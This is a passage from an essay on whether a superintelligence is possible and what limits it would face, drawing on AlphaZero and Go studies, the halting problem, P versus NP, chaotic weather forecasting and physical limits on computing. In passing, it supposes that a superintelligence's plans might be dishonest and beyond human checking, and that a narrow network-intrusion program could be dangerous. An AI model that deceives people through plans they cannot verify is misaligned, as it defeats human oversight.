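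They make a similar concession about the physical Church–Turing thesis. They claim only that we can never know a brain's equations and starting state, not that the brain would be uncomputable if we did. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce just one possible course of events in an unpredictable world. But a living person also follows a single course and gets by without being able to predict the world.

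The main reply is that matching a brain's performance needn't involve modelling a brain. Rapaport distinguishes *simulation*, which produces the same results by any method, from *emulation*, which also copies the method. Two people can sort a pack of cards in different ways and end up with identical packs. Most AI researchers are aiming for simulation. Rapaport also objects that the book treats "no known mathematics can do this" as if it meant "no mathematics ever could". The book supports the stronger claim partly by citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, but it offers no proof like Turing's that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

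People don't have perfect models of the world either. Simon questions whether we really cope with hurricanes, for instance, and suggests that our best tools for doing so are imperfect computer models. If rough models are enough for us, they may be enough for a machine. He also distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another of the same kind. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a realistic hurricane. Similarly, an exact copy of a person's mind might be impossible for the reasons Landgrebe and Smith give, which would prevent people from living on inside a computer, but building an intelligent machine doesn't require copying a particular mind.

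In an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that human dialogue can't be modelled mathematically, so programs can't emulate it. They concluded that AGI is impossible because it would have to emulate dialogue. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith correctly call such models partial, but partial models have gone much further than one would expect from the 2019 argument.

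Landgrebe and Smith distrust the test scores that people cite as evidence of general ability. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a widely used programming test, chosen because a strong model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions, probably because those solutions were in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests don't prove the ability is missing. New machine-made proofs are harder to explain as memory, though they could answer that mathematics has strict rules that everyday life lacks. They predict that machines will keep failing at tasks that are truly new to them, whereas people can respond sensibly to a new situation with no preparation. Researchers can test that prediction without agreeing on what a complex system is.

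If Landgrebe and Smith are right, no machine could master conversation, social life or open-ended work as people do, so none could be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Narrow superhuman systems would still be possible, and some could be dangerous. For example, a program that breaks into computer networks deals mostly with other machines, which follow the kind of strict rules that Landgrebe and Smith agree mathematics can describe.

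## Could a superintelligence have thoughts that no person could follow?

A chess program that runs a thousand times faster than an older copy of itself plays stronger chess, but the older copy could do the same things given enough time. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would have abilities that people couldn't match in practice, even with more time, more helpers and better notes. People disagree about whether such a mind is possible, and programs that play chess and Go now provide some evidence.

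### Chimpanzees, missing talents and closed questions

The usual argument for a difference in kind starts with other animals. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours and consists of the same types of cell. Yet no chimpanzee will follow Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number, no matter how slowly we present it or how many other chimpanzees help. If a fairly modest difference in brains puts number theory beyond chimpanzees, a further difference might let a machine understand subjects that we can't. We might not notice the gap, since chimpanzees don't seem to notice that they are missing number theory.

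People also differ from one another in particular abilities, and *Superintelligence 5* uses this as a second comparison. Even a very clever person with face blindness can see a friend's eyes, nose and mouth clearly and still not recognise the friend. There may be other useful abilities that no human has, and the guide suggests listing some and asking what people could achieve with them. One candidate is picturing four-dimensional shapes. People can often work around a missing ability, though slowly and awkwardly. Mathematicians already know a great deal about four-dimensional shapes because they can work with equations instead of pictures, and a person with face blindness can learn to identify friends by voice or walk.

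The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that some subjects are closed to us. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to an understanding of it. A monkey may be able to understand things that a rat can't, and a person may be able to understand things that a monkey can't. His main human example is how the brain produces consciousness, which he thinks some natural property of the brain explains. We know consciousness by introspection, which doesn't show us the brain, and we know the brain by observing it, which shows us only cells and chemistry. McGinn argues that neither method leads to the property that connects them.

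This is a stronger claim than Bostrom's, because extra time wouldn't help. It is also hard to test, since an unsolved problem looks the same whether it is beyond human understanding or merely difficult. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within 30 years, chemists and physicists were identifying elements in the Sun from the colours of its light.

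The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with monkeys fails. A monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand a question about them, whereas people do understand the questions that McGinn considers closed to us. Dennett is right about this difference, but understanding a question doesn't guarantee that we could understand the answer. There may also be questions that we can't ask, which wouldn't appear on anyone's list of unsolved problems.

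### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that has an explanation.

Deutsch's argument draws on the history of computers. Early calculating machines could do only the jobs they were built for. Adding a few features, mainly the ability to store and follow any program, produced a universal machine. Better hardware has since made calculations faster but hasn't changed which ones are possible. Deutsch thinks that human minds crossed a similar threshold for explanations and that chimpanzees didn't. If so, the gap between chimpanzees and people is no reason to expect another gap above people, because there is no level beyond universality. A superintelligence could then have only more speed and memory than people, who can add both by using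 computers.

Deutsch also compares believing in truths beyond all human explanation to believing in the supernatural. He argues that if such truths affected the part of the world we do understand, our explanations of that part would hold only by luck. This goes too far, because what chimpanzees know about finding fruit is reliable even though they can't understand electricity.

Some critics of the word "superintelligence" make a related argument. They say that a machine that thinks faster, remembers more and runs in many copies still does what we do, only with better tools. In one version, there are only eight possible basic ways for a mind to deal with conflicting demands and limited resources. Even if that list were complete, it would tell us little about what a mind can do, because that depends mostly on how the mind combines its basic operations. A Turing machine has fewer than eight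 basic operations, and they are enough both for a program that adds two numbers and for one that beats every human at Go.

A more serious problem with Deutsch's argument is that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. With enough paper, a person could carry out any computation that a superintelligence performs. But Searle's man in the room could carry out a conversation in Chinese without learning what it was about, and someone doing a superintelligence's arithmetic might not know what the result means. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man still doesn't. Universality guarantees only that the person would get the same answers. The claim that people can also grasp every explanation is a separate conjecture, which McGinn denies.

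### One word in 30,000 years

Using the guarantee would also take a very long time. Suppose that a large language model uses 500 billion weights to produce each word, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 10^12 operations in total. A person who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to produce one word and more than nine million years to produce a 300-word answer. Even a million people working day and night for a century could do only about 3 × 10^15 operations, enough for roughly 3,000 words.

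In one way these figures exaggerate the gap. An office worker can write 3,000 words in a day or two without imitating a language model, and people might also find a faster method of reaching a superintelligence's conclusions. But the universality argument shows only that imitation would work, and imitation takes 32,000 years a word.

"Possible in principle" is the relevant sense for McGinn's question of whether some truths are closed to human minds however long they have, but not for predicting what a superintelligence could do that we couldn't. A thief could in principle open any safe by trying every combination, but it would usually take too long. Deutsch's view directly conflicts with McGinn's, but a quality superintelligence might still be possible even if Deutsch is right about everything, because Bostrom defined it by what people can't manage in practice.

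Speed and quality are easy to tell apart in a dog, which can't use notes and so gains little from extra time. They are much harder to tell apart in people. Psychologists estimate that a person can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. Suppose that an investigator has 1,000 facts about a case, and that the solution lies in a particular combination of them. If she spends ten seconds on each combination and never stops, the search takes this long:

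| Facts in the combination | Number of combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 499,500 | 58 days |
| Three | About 166 million | 53 years |
| Four | About 41 billion | 13,000 years |

A real investigator would do better by guessing which facts matter. But if the facts gave her no clue about which ones mattered, a mind that could compare all 1,000 at once might immediately see something she couldn't find in a lifetime. To her it would look like a different kind of insight, even though she could make each of the comparisons herself.

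One practical way to tell whether a machine's thinking differs from a person's in kind or is only faster would be to write out its reasoning and give it to a trained person. If the person could follow it in a reasonable time, the machine was only faster. If the reasoning ran to a million pages and couldn't be compressed, the person would never finish it, and for practical purposes the difference would be one of kind. Most long strings of digits can't be compressed, and some truths may likewise have no short justification.

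### Finding, checking and understanding

"Following" a thought can mean finding an answer, checking somebody else's answer, or understanding why it is right. A person can often do one of these without being able to do another.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, because the checker has one candidate to test while the finder may have to search through an enormous number. The obvious way to split 8,051 into two smaller factors is to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, which succeeds at the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers split a 250-digit number into two 125-digit primes, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. Someone with a pencil could check their answer in a few days, with 15,625 single-digit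 multiplications and a lot of adding up.

Understanding an answer takes more than checking it. Someone might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This person has found the factors 83 and 97 without any search and knows why they work. The same method splits 8,091, which is 90² − 3², into 87 × 93. A person who only checked that 83 × 97 = 8,051 couldn't use that result to factor 8,091. The ability to handle new cases is a good practical test of understanding, and researchers can apply it to people who learn from machines.

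A superintelligence could therefore be far better than us at finding answers while we could still check them. We are roughly in this position with many of the machine-made proofs of 2026, which proof assistants can verify line by line. We would be worse off with answers that we could neither check nor understand.

### Chess endings and a 200-terabyte proof

Computers have already produced results that nobody understands in this sense. An endgame table records the outcome of perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left. A program builds it backwards. It marks all the checkmates, then the positions from which a player can checkmate in one move, then those in which the opponent can't avoid such a position, and so on until nothing remains to mark. By 2012 a group in Moscow had done this for nearly all of the hundreds of trillions of positions with up to seven pieces.

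In one of those positions, a player can force checkmate in 549 moves, whereas a typical tournament game lasts about 40. For long stretches nothing seems to happen, and experts can't explain why one king move wins while the move next to it doesn't. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé said a grandmaster would play earlier, shorter wins of this type no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. Yet a program can confirm that the table is right by checking that the entry for each position agrees with the entries for the positions one move later.

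Mathematics has a similar case. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5 (9 + 16 = 25). The mathematician Ronald Graham asked whether anyone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple was all one colour. The colour of one number can limit the choices for others. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue, and because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple, 12 and 13 can't both be blue.

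In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled the question by computer. They found a colouring that works for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none works up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,300 ways to colour that many numbers, but symmetries and other shortcuts reduced the work to about a trillion cases, which 800 processors checked in two days. The full proof is about 200 terabytes long. A person reading 25 characters a second would need about 250,000 years to read it.

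A patient person could check the successful colouring in a week or so, because there are fewer than 10,000 triples among the numbers up to 7,824. A program has to check the whole proof that no colouring reaches 7,825, and one has done so. Nobody knows of a reason why the limit should be 7,825 rather than some other number.

A result can be correct or useful even if nobody can explain it to a person. The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof is correct whether or not anyone can read it, and a player who consulted the endgame table would win. Those who think the "super" lies in the equipment sometimes argue that a result nobody can explain isn't intelligent. In their view, a proof that no mathematician could follow would be a failure to communicate.

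Neither example is quite a thought that people can't follow. People understand the methods because they wrote the programs, which found their answers by going through cases. There may be no deeper reason for a superintelligence to grasp. To find out whether a machine can have *ideas* that we can't understand, we need a program that has learned something general.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

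AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It was given the rules but no human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from the numbers inside the network.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people don't have. The researchers represented a concept as a direction among AlphaZero's internal numbers, so that a position scores higher when the concept is more strongly present. To find candidates, they took positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then looked for directions that gave higher scores to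 positions along AlphaZero's preferred continuation than to positions along worse ones.

Many candidate concepts were already well known or applied to only one position, so the team used two filters. To count as useful, a concept had to be teachable to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that hadn't learned it. The novelty filter kept only concepts that AlphaZero's games represented better than grandmasters' games did. Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates passed both.

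An idea that takes a long time to discover can be learned quickly from examples. After a short course of examples, the student program reached a level on the chosen concept that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training to reach by itself.

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

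| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25 per cent) | 24 of 51 (47 per cent) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

One of the successful concepts involved quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and have the better position. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster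 called AlphaZero's move "clever". After scoring 0 out of 4 on this concept, the grandmaster solved two of the four new puzzles.

One failure involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the training, but rejected its move in a later puzzle because Black had a reply that tried to keep the extra material. That reply left Black's rook badly placed, according to AlphaZero's analysis. In their written comments, the players quite often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose something else, perhaps because they fell back on old habits instead of using the new idea.

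The result is encouraging, but four players are too few to establish much. There was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, and the researchers acknowledge that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves. The filters would also have removed any concept too hard for the weaker program to learn, so the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond people. It does show that a program's superhuman play can contain ideas that the best human players had missed and could partly learn from a few examples.

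Some of AlphaZero's advantage comes from its ability to calculate rather than from its ideas. Schut and colleagues point out that it can choose complicated positions that a person would avoid, because it can calculate its way through them. People have limited time and energy in a game, so they often prefer a simpler move that is slightly worse. Even a grandmaster who understands exactly why AlphaZero's plan works might be unwise to try it.

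### Go players after AlphaGo

The entire Go profession has gone through something like this experiment. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. AlphaGo had calculated the chance that a human would play it as 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A year later an improved version beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, who concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him and reports that a newer version, AlphaGo Zero, soon beat the one he had lost to by 89 games to 11.

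In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021 with the moves it rated best. The quality of human moves had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and their new moves improved. Before the superhuman programs, a move that departed from known sequences scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, it scored only about 0.09 points lower.

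There is good evidence that players absorbed some general principles and did not just memorise the programs' moves. Memorisation alone should not improve moves that differ from KataGo's choice, but Shin and colleagues found a similar rise in quality among the 60 per cent of moves that did differ. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Absorbing general principles is the same test of understanding that the factoring example suggested.

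The evidence that the programs caused the change is also fairly strong. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software. They didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

People learned only a limited amount, though. Professional games often last more than 200 moves, but Shin and colleagues analysed only the first 60 of each game, because earlier work suggested that players had learned from the programs mainly in that part. The gain in quality levelled off in under two years, at about two percentage points by the measure that *Computers and chess masters* reports. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

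A large gap remained between human players and go programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so if the two figures are comparable, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Professionals can follow many of the programs' ideas once they see them, but still can't come up with enough of them during a game to compete.

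### Beyond board games

Board games are unusually favourable to the student. The rules never change, a program can supply any number of examples with reliable answers, and the result of a game soon reveals whether a strange idea was good. A general superintelligence would also work on subjects such as medicine and economics, where none of this holds. But it might be a much better teacher than AlphaZero, which can't explain itself in words. It could find out what a particular student had misunderstood and try another explanation.

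It isn't clear how alien a superintelligence's concepts would be. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, that people form compact ideas because they can take in and pass on only a little information at a time through speech. A machine that exchanges data millions of times faster may not need to summarise as much, and its concepts might be too detailed for us to hold in mind. Present language models are less foreign than this suggests, because they learn mostly from human writing.

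That origin might also limit them. The same report discusses an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that a system trained on human ideas can recombine them with superhuman speed and memory but can't form fundamentally new ones. It uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity, which are combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field, and transforming the field itself. Move 37 was exploratory, since Go already existed. In 2025, Demis Hassabis proposed testing for transformative creativity by seeing whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity. He thought no system could do so at the time.

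AlphaZero is evidence that a program can form useful concepts without human examples, at least when people give it the rules and a way to score itself. The barrier, if it is real, may therefore be a limit of one training method and not of machines in general. But a machine that passed Hassabis's test still wouldn't have had a thought that nobody can follow. Einstein needed about eight years to get from his first ideas on gravity to the finished theory, and physics students now learn it in a term or two. Most great human discoveries have been much harder to make than to learn, which gives Deutsch's optimism some support. The sample is biased, though, because a discovery that nobody else could learn would never have entered the textbooks.

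I think a superintelligence would probably have some thoughts that no person could follow in practice, because some correct reasoning is too long and has no short version. The evidence from chess and Go gives no reason to think that most of its useful ideas would be impossible to follow. Nobody has shown that any idea is closed to us in McGinn's sense, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

If people could neither understand nor check a superintelligence's plan, they couldn't tell whether it was brilliant, mistaken or dishonest. They would have to judge it by its results. Some commentators who watched Move 37 thought it was a mistake, and they learned otherwise within a few hours. It might take decades to find out whether a plan to reorganise a country's economy was a good one.

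## What could no mind do, however intelligent?

Even a mind whose thoughts no person could follow would have limits. Genewein and colleagues list six sources of them: logic, the difficulty of computation, ignorance, the time that real events take, the work of moving matter, and fundamental physics. These limits differ in how firm they are and how much room they leave above human ability. For example, a proof in logic would hold in any universe, but it may rule out very little that anyone wants to do.

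### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops, while one that keeps adding 1 and printing the result runs forever. The halting problem is to work out whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. No algorithm can do this for every program and input, and there is a short proof of this that goes back to Turing's work of 1936.

Suppose someone has written a program, H, that can always tell whether a given program will stop on a given input. A programmer could use H to build a second program, D. When D receives the code of a program, it uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops. So when D receives its own code, it does the opposite of whatever H answers. H is therefore wrong about D, which means H cannot exist.

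The proof assumes nothing about H except that it is an algorithm, so making H more intelligent doesn't help. A mind could escape the result only by using a physical process that no computer can simulate, as Penrose believes brains do. By a similar argument, no superintelligence could correctly tell a person what they will do if that person is able and determined to do the opposite, although it might predict correctly if it kept the prediction secret.

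The mathematician Henry Rice extended the result in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. He proved that if a yes-or-no question about a program's behaviour has different answers for different programs, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. A superintelligence therefore couldn't have a perfect method for telling whether an arbitrary program contains a bug or will ever delete a file. It could do what human programmers already do, which is to use a method that sometimes returns "don't know", or to write its own programs in a simple style that makes them easy to prove correct.

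None of this rules out understanding a particular program. In 2024 a group made up largely of amateurs finished working out which Turing machines with two symbols and five internal states eventually stop when started on a blank tape. There are about 17 trillion such machines, and the slowest one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. But mathematicians have also designed a machine with fewer than 800 states that stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict one another. If the axioms are consistent, this machine runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem that can't be proved from the axioms.

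The standard axioms stop being enough somewhere between five states and 800, and a superintelligence could probably get much further into that range than we have. Some of the results would greatly interest mathematicians. For instance, a short program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and knowing whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. But an engineer who wants a better battery doesn't need a method that works for every possible program.

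### P, NP and searches that double

A computable problem can still take too long to solve. Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if some algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. They put it in the class NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving it.

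The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability, which asks whether a set of yes-or-no choices can meet a list of conditions. Suppose a host must invite Ann or Bob, can't invite both Bob and Carol, and can't invite Ann without Carol. Inviting Ann and Carol but not Bob meets all three conditions, and checking this takes a moment. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the obvious way to find a solution for a long guest list is to try all 2^n combinations of the n choices. Each extra guest doubles the work. The table shows how long this would take a computer testing a billion billion (10^18) combinations a second.

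| Possible guests | Combinations | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | About a second |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Two weeks |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 42 billion years |

A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more guests in the same time. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that all the matter in the universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the universe began. A party with 400 possible guests has more combinations than that. Computing for its entire history, the whole universe could therefore handle only about five times as many guests as this computer handles in two weeks.

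A cleverer method might avoid the search. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would lead to a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (that is, that P and NP are different), but nobody has proved it. This limit is therefore less certain than the one set by the halting problem, and a superintelligence might discover that it doesn't exist. If P and NP were equal and the algorithm were practical, finding a mathematical proof of reasonable length would no longer be much harder than checking one.

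An algorithm can be fast in this technical sense and still be impractical. A problem that could be solved in n^50 steps would be in P, but for 100 guests it would take 10^100 steps. The same caution applies to the algorithms behind the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis claimed in October 2026. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with AI help, Majdoddin (2026) calculates that no algorithm built on the same plan as Anthropic's would save any time on the general problem below about 2^6000 variables.

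### Why hard problems are often easy in practice

NP-completeness describes the worst cases, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing than the worst case would need. When conditions of three parts each are generated at random, satisfiability is hardest at around 4.3 conditions per choice. With far fewer conditions, solutions are plentiful and easy to find, and with far more, a contradiction usually turns up early. Engineering problems often have a regular structure, and programs that exploit it can solve some with millions of variables. The proof about colouring Pythagorean triples relied on similar shortcuts.

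Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is at least as hard as any problem in NP, but in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. People also rarely need the best possible answer. A delivery company would be happy with a route 2 per cent longer than the shortest, and ordinary software can find one that close for much larger sets.

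In simplified models of protein folding, finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of amino acids is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second, and AlphaFold predicts most of their shapes well. Evolution has kept chains that fold reliably, so the proteins in our bodies are not the worst cases. A superintelligence designing new proteins could also avoid the hard cases.

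The limit is most likely to matter where someone has deliberately made a problem hard. A modern 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values, and designers choose the encryption method so that the messages contain no pattern that would narrow the search. A superintelligence might find a mathematical flaw that people have missed. If there were no flaw, stealing the key would be more practical than searching for it.

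### Chaos and the weather forecast

A mind can also fail to predict something because it doesn't know exactly how things stand now. In a chaotic system such as the weather, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. In the simplest description, any error doubles every d days. If the error at the start is e, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, the forecast lasts for

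T = d × log₂(E / e)

days. The logarithm is the number of times the error can double before it grows too large. Suppose that errors double every two days and that the starting error is 1 per cent of E. The forecast then lasts about 13 days. Measurements ten times as precise would extend it to 20 days, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 days. Each further week requires another tenfold improvement, and a 90-day forecast would need measurements about 350 billion times as precise as the original ones. More intelligence would help a forecaster use the measurements well, but it couldn't replace decimal places that nobody had measured.

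The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than this formula implies. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in models based on the equations of physics, the smallest starting errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. As a result, each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less time than the one before. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this rapid early growth, and think it sets a final limit of about two weeks on forecasts of the weather on a particular day.

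*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, although people usually credit Edward Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

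To test the limit, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere at each of 732 times in 2020. They then compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have made the forecast more accurate, and ran it again with those changes. They repeated this many times, beginning with a two-day forecast and gradually lengthening it.

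The adjusted starting states reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent, and each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77 per cent. In a smaller set of 61 cases, fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and were still better than chance at 33 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting state required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present the result as evidence that some starting states lead to a successful month-long forecast.

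They may have fitted the starting state to the answer. They replied, reasonably, that the starting state contained only 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the month of weather it had to reproduce, and that the average change was about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere. But at four days the changes reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent and that of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 per cent, which suggests that many of the changes compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the record of the weather.

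Vonich and Hakim's later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthens this doubt. In one experiment, they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, using a correction with about 0.25 per cent as many parameters as the model. The error at ten days again fell by about 86 per cent. In another, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. GraphCast's benefit from the starting state alone then fell from 79 to 31 per cent. They now say that possible overfitting makes them less sure that the month-long forecasts reveal a longer limit in the atmosphere.

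GraphCast may also be unsuitable for the test. Neural networks that forecast weather generally lack the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent ones still fail to reproduce the fast early growth of tiny errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this is because the training data leave out small, fast movements of the air. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in one-hour steps shows error growth closer to the butterfly effect than the version that uses one-day steps, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days instead of 9.3. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, which does contain small movements, so perhaps errors in those movements have little effect on large weather systems. The doubts about fitting make it hard to tell whether they are right. GraphCast's grid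 is also too coarse to represent a single thunderstorm, so the result may apply only to large weather systems.

The limit on weather forecasting may be closer to what people can already do than any other limit considered here. People can now forecast large weather systems well for nine or ten days ahead. If the limit is two weeks, no mind could forecast much further, and even a limit of a month would extend today's range only about threefold.

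Other chaotic systems can be predicted much further ahead. Errors in the predicted positions of the planets grow about tenfold in ten million years, so astronomers can say where Mars will be a century from now. Chaos also doesn't prevent a mind from controlling what it can't predict. A pilot can't forecast each gust of wind, but she can correct for it when it comes, and a machine with faster reactions could correct sooner.

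### Landauer's limit, Lloyd's kilogram and the speed of light

Physics limits how much any computer can do with a given amount of energy, matter and time. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives this minimum as kT ln 2 joules per bit, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules.

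The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Nobody knows how much computing it does, but we can make a rough estimate. It has between 10^14 and 10^15 connections between nerve cells, and if each passes on about one signal a second, the total is at most about 10^15 signals a second. Other reasonable methods give answers a hundred times higher or lower. At 10^15 signals a second, each signal uses about 2 × 10^(−14) joules, nearly seven million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. A signal may do more work than erasing one bit, so the real gap could be smaller, but there is clearly a lot of room for a machine to do more with the same power.

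A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit. Quantum mechanics separately limits a computer's speed. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10^(−34) joule seconds. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applies this limit to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, so the computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, on a memory of about 10^31 bits.

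This limit is about 10^35 times the estimate for the brain. No engineer is likely to get close, because the computer would have to convert all its mass to energy and would be as hot as a nuclear explosion. Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits. But a machine that fell short of the limit by a factor of 10^18 would still do 10^17 times as many operations as a brain.

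A one-kilogram computer working at the limits of physics could perform about 2 × 10^58 operations in a year. That is enough to test every combination of about 190 guests, if each test took one operation. Each additional guest doubles the number of combinations, so faster hardware would help little, and a superintelligence would still need good methods.

The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. Signals in nerves travel at up to about 100 metres a second, so one takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could be as closely connected as a brain if its signals moved at the speed of light. But if its parts worked a million times faster than nerve cells, it would have to fit within about half a metre to keep the same balance between thinking and communicating. A mind spread across the Earth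 could think very fast in each place, but a signal from the far side would take at least a fifteenth of a second to arrive. A message to Mars takes at least three minutes, so a superintelligence on Earth would have to send a copy of itself to steer a vehicle there around sudden obstacles.

### Do these limits rule out halting ageing?

These limits exclude an all-knowing or all-powerful mind. No mind that runs on a computer can work out what every program will do, and none could forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year. However, Genewein and colleagues point out that these limits don't easily settle whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times.

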